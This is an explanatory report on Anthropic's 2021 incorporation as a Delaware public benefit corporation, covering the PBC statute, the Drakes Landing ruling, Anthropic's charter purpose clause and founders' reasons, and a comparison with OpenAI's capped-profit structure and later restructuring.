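# Anthropic's incorporation as a public benefit corporation in 2021

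## What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, incorporated in Delaware in early 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The strength of Anthropic's commitment depends on what Delaware law requires of a PBC and who can sue if its directors fall short.

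### The ordinary corporation

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, which runs the business or oversees the executives who run it. Stockholders can vote directors out or sue them, either for a wrong to the stockholders themselves or on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). These suits rest on the fiduciary duties that directors owe the company and its stockholders. The duty of care requires directors, among other things, to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty bars them from putting their own interests first.

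Those duties require directors to try to increase the company's long-run value for its stockholders. Vice Chancellor Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears the state's corporate disputes, restated this rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). Employees, customers or the wider public may also benefit, but directors may favor them only as a means of increasing that value.

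In practice, directors have wide discretion. Judges review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. If directors had no personal stake, informed themselves and acted in good faith, the court will uphold a decision with any rational business purpose. A board can give to charity or pay its staff more than it has to, because a judge will accept that the spending may pay off later.

Chancellor Chandler set a limit on that latitude in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). The online classifieds company craigslist had three stockholders: its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, who together held a majority, and eBay, which held 28.4%. Newmark and Buckmaster ran the site largely as a community service and charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, they adopted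 several measures against eBay, including a "poison pill" that restricted it from buying more craigslist shares and made its existing stake harder to sell. They argued that they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from a profit-minded owner who might take over after their deaths.

Chandler struck down the poison pill. The evidence showed that the two directors had acted to punish eBay for competing. Chandler also rejected their argument itself, because directors of a for-profit corporation cannot defend a policy that openly aims not to maximize its economic value for stockholders, at least when some stockholders want a return. If Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected, Chandler wrote, "there would be no one to object".

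Chandler reviewed the poison pill under enhanced scrutiny, which requires directors to show that they acted reasonably, because directors can use a pill to entrench themselves. The ruling does not cover everyday spending, which courts review under the more lenient business judgment rule. An AI company organized as an ordinary corporation could therefore spend heavily on safety research, on the ground that accidents are bad for business. But its directors would face legal trouble if they told minority investors that they had given up on profit as a goal.

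Directors have the least discretion when they sell control of the company. In Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board selling control must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. The Delaware judge Leo Strine explained in a 2014 article, which Cook quotes, that the board therefore cannot accept a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder would treat employees better or be a more responsible steward of the company's assets. This is probably the most troubling part of the ordinary rules for founders who worry about who might control their technology in the future.

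### The PBC statute, section by section

Delaware created the PBC in August 2013 by adding a subchapter to its corporation law. Section 361 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* applies the ordinary rules except where the subchapter changes them. So a PBC's stockholders elect and remove its directors as any other company's stockholders do.

Under section 362, a PBC must name one or more specific public benefits in its charter and state in the charter's heading that it is a PBC. The section defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduced negative effect, on any people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. This includes scientific, technological, artistic and religious effects. The Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2021) has the same wording, so Anthropic's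 founders had to work with this definition when they drafted their purpose clause.

The section sets no test of how precise or ambitious the purpose must be. In *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a practice note for lawyers, Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) advise companies to choose a purpose narrower than a general benefit to society but broad enough to still apply if their methods change. For example, a company that feeds schoolchildren should name nutritious meals as its purpose and leave out how it currently provides them.

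The central duty, in section 365(a), is that the board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances the three interests. A board that ignored one of them altogether would break the law. But the section does not rank the interests or give a formula for trading one against another, and Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo point out that the public benefit has no priority. Suppose a PBC can release a profitable product now or spend six months making it safer for the public. Its directors may choose the delay without having to argue that it will eventually make up for the lost revenue. They may also release the product now, if they have weighed the public's interest and have a rational basis for their choice.

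Section 365(b) limits who can hold directors to this duty. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person stands to gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A person injured by a PBC's product may still have a claim under other laws, such as negligence law, but cannot sue the directors for failing to balance interests properly.

Under the safe harbor in the same subsection, a director's balancing decision satisfies the director's fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is a low bar, since a decision meets it if some sensible person would have approved.

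Section 366 deals with information. At least once every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must contain:

- the objectives that the board has set
- the standards that the board uses to measure progress
- factual information based on those standards
- an assessment of whether the company has met its objectives.

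The board sets both the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, unless its own charter or bylaws require it. Many other states require more, including third-party evaluations and public annual reports, according to the law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020). Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for example, originally incorporated as a benefit corporation in Nevada. State law there required it to get an outside assessment every year and to publish a report on its public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

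Section 367 further restricts lawsuits to enforce the balancing requirement. Only stockholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than the value of a 2% stake. The subchapter gives no regulator or attorney general a role in enforcing the requirement.

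Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo suggest two allegations a qualifying stockholder could make. The first is that the directors stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or pursued it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it. The second is that the directors pursued all three but made a trade-off that no rational person would make. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo add that the interests of everyone a company affects may be too broad a category to hold directors to, so the specific benefit in the charter matters more for accountability. Only investors can sue over a neglected public benefit, and they may well have profited from the neglect.

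### The 2020 amendments and the vote to leave

Anthropic's founders incorporated under a version of the statute that was less than a year old. On July 16, 2020, Delaware's governor signed *House Bill No. 341* (2020), which loosened the PBC rules in three places. Most of the changes to those rules took effect immediately.

The 2020 bill's biggest change was to cut the vote required to enter or leave the form from two-thirds of the voting stock to a simple majority. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) had required the two-thirds vote for an ordinary company to become a PBC, and for a PBC to delete or reword its public benefit or to merge into a company without the same purpose. The bill also abolished a right in the earlier rules that let some stockholders who opposed a conversion into a PBC demand an appraisal, in which the court determines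 the fair value of their shares so that they can cash out.

Under the old rule, holders of 34 million of a company's 100 million voting shares could keep it a PBC against the wishes of everyone else. They would need 50 million under the new rule. Founders with 40% of the votes would have had a veto in 2019 but would not have one today.

This makes PBC status a weak commitment by itself. The board has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, which gives some protection, but in an ordinary voting structure the same majority of stockholders also elects the board. Founders who want stronger protection have to write it into the charter. Section 102(b)(4) of the corporation law allows a charter to require a larger vote than the statutory minimum for any corporate action, including a larger vote of a particular class of stock. How hard it is for a given PBC to abandon its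 purpose therefore depends on its charter and on who holds its voting shares.

The bill also lowered the legal risk of serving as a PBC director. Under section 365(c), owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. That matters at startups, where founders often sit on the board and hold large stakes. Under the same subsection, when a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise.

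The second rule largely determines what a lawsuit can achieve. Delaware lets companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though never for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Section 365(c) treats a failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest as neither disloyal nor in bad faith, so the clause covers it. Where a charter has this clause, stockholders who prove such a failure can ask a judge to order or forbid an action, but they cannot collect damages from the directors. Finally, the bill clarified that the 2% threshold applies to every kind of suit over balancing, including suits that stockholders bring in their own name.

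### Drakes Landing and the sale of control

Courts have had few chances to apply these rules. The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs on public markets or heading there in 2026, but described the case law on their directors' duties as scarce. Drakes Landing, which Cook decided on July 29, 2026, was the first case on whether the Revlon duty applies to a PBC.

The company in the case, MPower Financing, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was going to miss the deadline. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held about $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock. One day before the deadline, they proposed $20 million in new financing, along with the right to convert their old debt into shares at $2.04 each. MPower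 had sold shares at $15.50 in 2021. Conversion would give the two firms nearly 85% of the company.

MPower's board formed a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for similar funding with less dilution. A group of existing stockholders offered to raise $20 million, but the adviser turned them away. Stockholders with more than half of the shares wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote, but they never got one. On March 28, 2025, the committee approved a final version of the deal, with a loan of about $28 million and a slightly higher conversion price of $2.25. The two firms also gained the right to appoint seven directors. Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the common stock, far more than the 2% they needed, sued the committee members for breach of fiduciary duty and the two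 firms for aiding them.

Revlon would have applied to a deal like this at an ordinary company. Cook distinguished between Revlon as a standard of conduct, which is what directors must do, and as a standard of review, which is the test a court applies afterward. Delaware judges have often conflated the two. As a standard of conduct, Revlon requires directors to get the best price for stockholders. Cook reasoned that this duty does not bind PBC directors, because section 365(a) obliges them to weigh other interests too, so price cannot be their single goal.

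Cook left open how a court should review a change of control at a PBC. A change of control can tempt directors to act badly at a PBC as much as at any other company, so judges might still apply a version of enhanced scrutiny, which Cook called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. The court would ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook did not have to decide whether this standard applies, because the plaintiffs could not get past the safe harbor.

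The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were disinterested, so the remaining question was whether the members were informed. Cook again did not decide which test applies. One possible test is gross negligence, which in this setting means something close to recklessness, and the plaintiffs admitted that they could not show it. The other is whether the committee's efforts to inform itself were unreasonable. The plaintiffs failed that test too, because their complaint was entirely about the search for a better deal. Price concerns only one of the three interests that PBC directors must balance, and the complaint contained nothing about how the committee had informed itself on the other two.

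The safe harbor doesn't protect decisions that nobody of sound judgment would approve, but this exception didn't help the plaintiffs either. Cook read it as the doctrine of corporate waste, which applies only when a company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up, and MPower got cash that it badly needed. Because the safe harbor deems directors to have met their duties, the two investment firms also couldn't have aided a breach, and Cook dismissed the whole case.

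Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* warns boards that the ruling does not excuse them from a careful process, since the committee's independence and its search for alternatives featured prominently in the outcome. That is sound advice, but the ruling was generous to the directors on a point that matters more for the public benefit. The plaintiffs argued, late in the case, that nothing in the record showed the committee balancing anything. Cook answered that the plaintiffs had to allege specific facts showing that the committee had not done so, and that they could have used their right as stockholders to demand the company's books and records before suing.

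Cook's ruling does not bind the Delaware Supreme Court. The case also did not involve a claim that directors had sacrificed a public benefit for profit, because these plaintiffs wanted more money. The same safe harbor would apply to such a claim. Stockholders who brought one would probably have to start with the company's books and records, looking for evidence that the board never informed itself about the public benefit or had a conflict of interest when it decided.

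## The choice of 2021: the charter, the founders' reasons and the first reactions

### From OpenAI to the Series A

Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, the AI lab that had released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, became president. Most of the OpenAI staff who joined Anthropic had left OpenAI between December 2020 and January 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

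The siblings explained the move in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). The founders had worked together for years, and at OpenAI they were pursuing what Dario called a "focused bet" that AI would advance largely through bigger models and that safety research should therefore be built around them. They wanted an organization that made all its strategic decisions with this bet in mind. Large models take a great deal of computing power to train, so they also needed a legal form that could bring in money.

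Daniela Amodei put the founding at the beginning of 2021. Zawya's *ANTHROPIC PBC*, an entry in a commercial company directory, gives the incorporation date as January 26, 2021. The entry does not include the state, but the date is consistent with AI Business's finding that Anthropic registered in California on February 3. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, dates the founding to May 2021, when the company was about four months old and announced its funding.

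On May 28, 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, its first large round of investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors Anthropic named were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The money was for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems.

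The announcement describes Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company" and never mentions that it is a PBC. Dario Amodei came closest to mentioning it when he said that the investors "support us in this mission" and that the company expected to focus on research for the time being. The legal form was still public, as part of the company's registered name, Anthropic, PBC. The Series A documents also outlined a Long-Term Benefit Committee, the forerunner of the trust that now elects most of the board.

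### The purpose clause and its rewording

A PBC's charter must name the public benefit that its directors will weigh against profit. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained Anthropic's charter and its past versions from the State of Delaware and described them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on AI Lab Watch. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) later compared the purpose clauses.

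In the 2021 version of the charter, Anthropic's public benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", with the aim of "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 keeps the first part but changes the aim to "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic kept that aim in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

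The rewording had little legal effect. Both versions easily meet the statute's loose definition of a public benefit, and the first used two words, "cultural" and "technological", from the statute's list of effects that count. Directors still have to balance the same three interests, the safe harbor works the same way, and the same stockholders can sue. After the 2020 amendments, the change needed only a simple majority of the voting stock, unless the charter required more.

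The new wording changed what directors are supposed to weigh. The 2021 clause lists improvements that AI products might deliver quickly, such as better software or better teaching. Under that clause, a board that held back a useful product would be giving up some of the benefit it had promised to promote. Under the later clause, the board can more easily argue that a delay now will serve people in the future. But "long term" also gives the board more discretion in general, because nobody can check a prediction about humanity's distant future against this year's results.

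Both versions treat the development of advanced AI, if done responsibly, as the public benefit itself, and this similarity probably matters more than the difference between them. Anthropic's clause names a particular activity but sets a very broad aim for it. The clause gives a board little support for stopping AI development altogether, but would allow it to describe building faster as pursuing the mission. The only restraint is the word "responsibly", which the clause does not define.

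Anthropic has also worded its mission differently. A 2024 TIME article on the company's structure gave the mission as ensuring that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". The balancing requirement refers only to the benefit in the charter, so such wording does not bind directors in the same way.

### The founders' reasons

The fullest early account of why the founders chose the PBC form is the Future of Life Institute's interview with Daniela and Dario Amodei, published on March 4, 2022, more than a year after the incorporation. The siblings were also using the interview to recruit, so they had a reason to present the choice favorably.

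Daniela Amodei said that the founders had researched the options and chosen the PBC primarily for its flexibility. Anthropic could concentrate on research, as it was doing then, and sell products later if it wanted to. In a 2024 Stanford eCorner talk, *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI*, she said they had also considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation. Flexibility is a good reason to reject a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell to investors, but not an ordinary corporation, which can also do research first and sell products later.

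Protection from lawsuits is a better reason to prefer a PBC to an ordinary corporation. Daniela Amodei said that a PBC has more legal protection from its stockholders when pursuing its mission keeps it from maximizing their returns. She also valued the form as a way to tell investors and employees in advance what would happen if profit and mission conflicted. She said some of them saw the form as a positive thing about Anthropic rather than an obstacle.

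Dario Amodei thought that these expectations might matter more than the legal structure. He said that by choosing the form, Anthropic told investors, employees and the outside world that it was a for-profit company that might well release products, and that it took its mission seriously because AI was an unusual business, "more fraught with market externalities" than making electric cars or widgets. An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. His examples in the TIME article were AI models that act autonomously, threats to national security and upheaval in the economy.

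In theory, the PBC form addresses this problem, because directors have to consider harm to outsiders even when it would never cost stockholders anything. But outsiders can't enforce that duty, so they depend on the directors to take it seriously.

The argument about expectations does not rely on courts. Investors who buy shares in a PBC can't easily complain later that the mission surprised them, and those who dislike the idea can stay away. But PBC status by itself is a fairly weak sign of commitment, since a company can easily give it up. In 2021 the message also probably reached investors and staff better than the outside world, since Anthropic left it out of the Series A announcement.

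Anthropic's lawyers gave a similar account a year and a half after the interview. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) call the PBC form the company's "first step". They were explaining their own client's choices and had helped design the trust that followed. They write that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet limit the companies building it. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and commercial success. They therefore wanted a structure that committed the company to safety and still let investors make a profit.

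TIME reported that Anthropic's choice of structure went against the advice of venture capitalists, who usually tell founders to innovate on the product and leave the structure of the business alone. But the PBC was the less unusual part of Anthropic's design. In 2022, Daniela Amodei described it as close to any standard company and said it had little bearing on decisions about products and revenue unless profit and mission conflicted.

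### Withholding a model, or releasing it

In the 2022 interview, Daniela Amodei said that if profit and public benefit ever came into conflict, "it was legally in place that the latter one would win". Delaware law allows that outcome but does not require it.

Her example shows the difference. Suppose Anthropic builds a language model and finds that some of its outputs are toxic or otherwise unsafe. The company wants to do more safety research before releasing it, but some stockholders want the revenue now. The board studies the test results, hears what a delay would cost and votes to wait.

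Amodei said that stockholders could not sue over a decision like this, though she added that she was not a lawyer. Holders of 2% of the shares could in fact sue, but they would almost certainly lose. The directors informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, and many sensible people would hold back an unsafe model. The safe harbor therefore protects the decision, much as Amodei said it would.

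Now suppose the same board reads the same test results and votes to release the model the next day. The directors reason that the bad outputs are rare, that filters will catch most of them and that the revenue will pay for more safety research. They could add that Anthropic will learn from how people use the model. Dario Amodei named learning and iteration as benefits of deployment in the same interview. They could also cite the founders' belief, which Morley and colleagues describe, that a company has to succeed commercially to lead on safety.

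This decision is also informed and disinterested, and some people of sound judgment would approve of it, so the safe harbor protects it equally. A stockholder who thought the board had sacrificed the public interest for profit would lose a lawsuit for the same reason as one who had wanted the profit.

The safe harbor has limits in both cases. It would not protect directors who approved the release without looking at the safety results, or who stood to gain personally from a contract that depended on it. It would also not cover a release so reckless that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. These exceptions mostly concern how the board decides, and a careful board can avoid them whichever way it votes.

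The example also overstates how constrained an ordinary corporation is. Amodei suggested that its stockholders could demand that it turn the model into a product, but its board could probably withhold the model too, by arguing that a dangerous product would drive away customers. The PBC form helps when the directors can no longer make that argument and have to admit that stockholders will never recover the cost of the delay.

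PBC status also gives directors more freedom to refuse an offer to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. He said the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

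By 2024 Daniela Amodei was describing the protection more cautiously. In the Stanford talk, she imagined Anthropic delaying the release of a future model, "Claude 7", because it was unsure whether the model was safe. She said the PBC form left the company "somewhat legally protected" from stockholder lawsuits, but that the protection was "not perfect". This description is much closer to the statute than her claim that the public benefit would win.

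In the TIME article that year, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said more directly that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Stockholders would find it harder to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, but Israel knew of no way for the public to sue directors who put profit first. Israel said the founders wanted this flexibility because a company gains commercially by getting the best model to market early, while its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it.

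Israel's phrase describes the result of a board's decision well but understates the duty to consider the public. Anthropic has described the rule in two ways, each partly accurate. Its Form S-1 says the company is "required to balance" the three interests, while an earlier page on its website, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, says Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to do so.

### The first reactions

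The Financial Times, Vox and TechCrunch all covered Anthropic's launch in 2021. AI Business, a trade news site, commented on the company's legal form on June 2, five days after the Series A announcement. One trade article is weak evidence of how people generally saw the choice, but it raised an objection that has lasted.

The article was skeptical, saying that Anthropic "claims to be" a public benefit corporation. It correctly pointed out that nobody audits or certifies the impact of a Delaware PBC, which only has to report to its stockholders every other year. This is a real weakness. Experts also told the Associated Press in November 2026 that Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

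AI Business was less accurate about what the form requires. It wrote that a Delaware company may use the PBC label if it thinks its work serves the public. The directors must also meet the balancing requirement, which stockholders can try to enforce in court.

The article also said that a PBC in California could not have distributed profits or dividends to anyone. This comparison with Delaware is misleading, because a "public benefit corporation" in California is a kind of nonprofit. The state's closest equivalent to a Delaware PBC is the "benefit corporation", a for-profit company that can pay dividends to its stockholders. A comparison with that form would have supported the article's main complaint, since California requires benefit corporations to publish an annual report that assesses their performance against a third party's standard.

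## How the form compared with OpenAI's capped-profit structure

### A partnership under a nonprofit

OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left, had a much less conventional structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. They knew of no existing legal form that would let them raise the money while serving OpenAI's mission, so they designed one.

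On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. It was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner is in charge and limited partners mostly supply money or work. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, whose first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published set of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei wrote most of the Charter while at OpenAI, according to TIME. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake at once, and only members without one could vote on decisions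 where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which became a partner in July 2019, was not part of the first round. By 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

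If a first-round investor put in $10 million and the stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion under OpenAI's cap and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. In a PBC such as Anthropic, the investor would keep the full $3 billion. If the stake grew to only $900 million, the investor would keep all of it under either structure. A lower cap would limit returns much sooner. With a cap of eight times the investment, for example, an investor whose $10 million became $300 million would keep $80 million.

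The first-round cap was so high that some people doubted it would make much difference. On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch reported their fear that OpenAI would end up like any other AI startup.

### The case for each design

The table compares the two companies as they stood in 2021.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects and removes directors | The nonprofit's board controls the business, and investors have no vote | Holders of voting stock |
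| To whom directors owe duties | The mission comes first, ahead of investors | The company and its stockholders, with a requirement to balance three interests |
| What happens to very large profits | Returns above each investor's cap go to the nonprofit | Stockholders share them without limit |
| Who can enforce the mission | State attorneys general | Stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares |

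The attorneys general have this role because OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere.

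On paper, OpenAI's structure was stricter, because its directors had to put the mission first rather than weigh it against profit. The cap also dealt with who should get the money if AI makes a few companies extraordinarily rich, which the PBC form doesn't address. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff, and most of the surplus would have gone to the nonprofit. But OpenAI's leaders wrote that they might change the arrangement "as the world changes", so its strength depended partly on the same leaders it was supposed to restrain.

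The PBC is simpler because investors buy ordinary shares and know roughly what rights come with them, whereas OpenAI had to open its investor paperwork with a warning that the mission came first. A PBC's directors also remain answerable to the company's investors. This can push directors toward profit, but it also lets investors remove a careless or misguided board. OpenAI's investors had no such power over the nonprofit's directors, and attorneys general supervise nonprofits from a fairly distant position.

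In 2022, the Amodeis gave their research strategy, flexibility and protection from lawsuits as reasons for choosing the PBC. TIME connected the choice to flaws the founders had seen in OpenAI's structure, writing that their experience there made them want to do things differently. Dario Amodei told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's governance "was the right approach", but by then he had watched OpenAI's board fire its chief executive, so his remark is weak evidence of what the founders thought in 2021.

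### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had the legal power to do this and no duty to protect investors, but the decision threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed the board to reverse it. Five days later, Altman returned as chief executive, and two of the directors who had voted to fire him resigned.

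The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was much weaker in practice than its documents suggested. No court overruled the board, and investors and employees could not vote the directors out, but OpenAI could hardly operate without their money and work. According to TIME, Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion and was entitled to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered that sum.

That weekend, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them all that it could not. One of his reasons was that every Anthropic director, including those elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company), owes fiduciary duties to stockholders. Directors with such duties probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board did.

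Dario Amodei said only that Anthropic's checks and balances made such a crisis "much harder", which is closer to the law. Any Delaware board can fire its chief executive, and courts would normally defer to its decision. Anthropic's directors, however, would first have to weigh the cost to stockholders. That duty is more reassuring to investors than to anyone who wants a board that will act against investors when safety requires it. TIME pointed out that directors elected by the Trust would in practice face much the same incentives as the others.

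In an Economist article that TIME quotes, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to fire Altman, wrote that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable without outside oversight, especially under "immense profit incentives".

### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

In 2024 OpenAI set out to turn its for-profit business into a PBC. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired a financial adviser to examine the deal. After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

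OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank reportedly depended on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

The reorganization abolished the profit caps. All stockholders now own the same type of stock and share proportionally in any increase in value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

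A $10 million stake in the new company that grew to $3 billion would pay its owner the full $3 billion, as it would at Anthropic. The nonprofit used to have a claim on everything above the caps. It now owns about a quarter of the company, plus whatever the warrant brings. This is probably a better deal for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, since it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. It could be a much worse deal if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its leaders predicted in 2019, although the warrant would make up some of the difference.

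In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argued for the trade. He wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives" and would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks.

The Foundation appoints every director of the PBC and can replace them at any time. It holds this power through a special class of shares, Class N. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that can vote for directors.

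Jennings and Bonta attached conditions before they agreed not to object. The Delaware announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) include these:

- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
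- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the PBC's mission.

The first condition replaces the usual balancing with a stricter rule for the most important decisions. In the earlier example, where a board has seen worrying test results and must decide whether to release a model, Anthropic's directors may consider the revenue the company would lose by waiting, but OpenAI's may not if the question is one of safety. The rule narrows the discretion of OpenAI's directors without removing it. They could still argue that a release would spread the benefits of AI, which is part of the mission, and they would often be the first to decide whether something is a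 safety issue.

The people who enforce these rules inside OpenAI also overlap considerably with the people they oversee. At first, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. The California agreement requires that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board, and that directors who serve on both boards take annual training on their duties to each. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to do so in November 2023, but the outcome gives some support to Weissman's doubts.

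The attorneys general's power is also limited. The Foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. California's agreement gives Bonta's office notice of major changes but no automatic veto. The office kept its existing legal powers, though, and can take disputes over the agreement to a San Francisco court and hire experts to review major transactions at the nonprofit's expense.

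### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024 to hold OpenAI to its original purpose, accusing Altman and others of abandoning the nonprofit mission for profit. He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

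On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors had answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so the ruling does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court.

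The dismissal removed one obstacle to a stock market listing for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially filed to go public, with the nonprofit still formally in control.

### Two public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are now both public benefit corporations, with the same safe harbor and the same 2% threshold for stockholder suits over balancing. Their remaining differences come mostly from their charters and who holds the votes. One nonprofit chooses OpenAI's entire board, while the Trust and the other voting stockholders each elect some of Anthropic's directors.

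The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. It can spend its wealth on the public, but it stands to lose a great deal if it holds back a profitable model. Anthropic's trustees do not face that conflict, because the Trust has no financial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic's closest equivalents to the Foundation's stake are its pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and its founders' promise to donate 80% of their wealth, both of which ABC News reported in November 2026.

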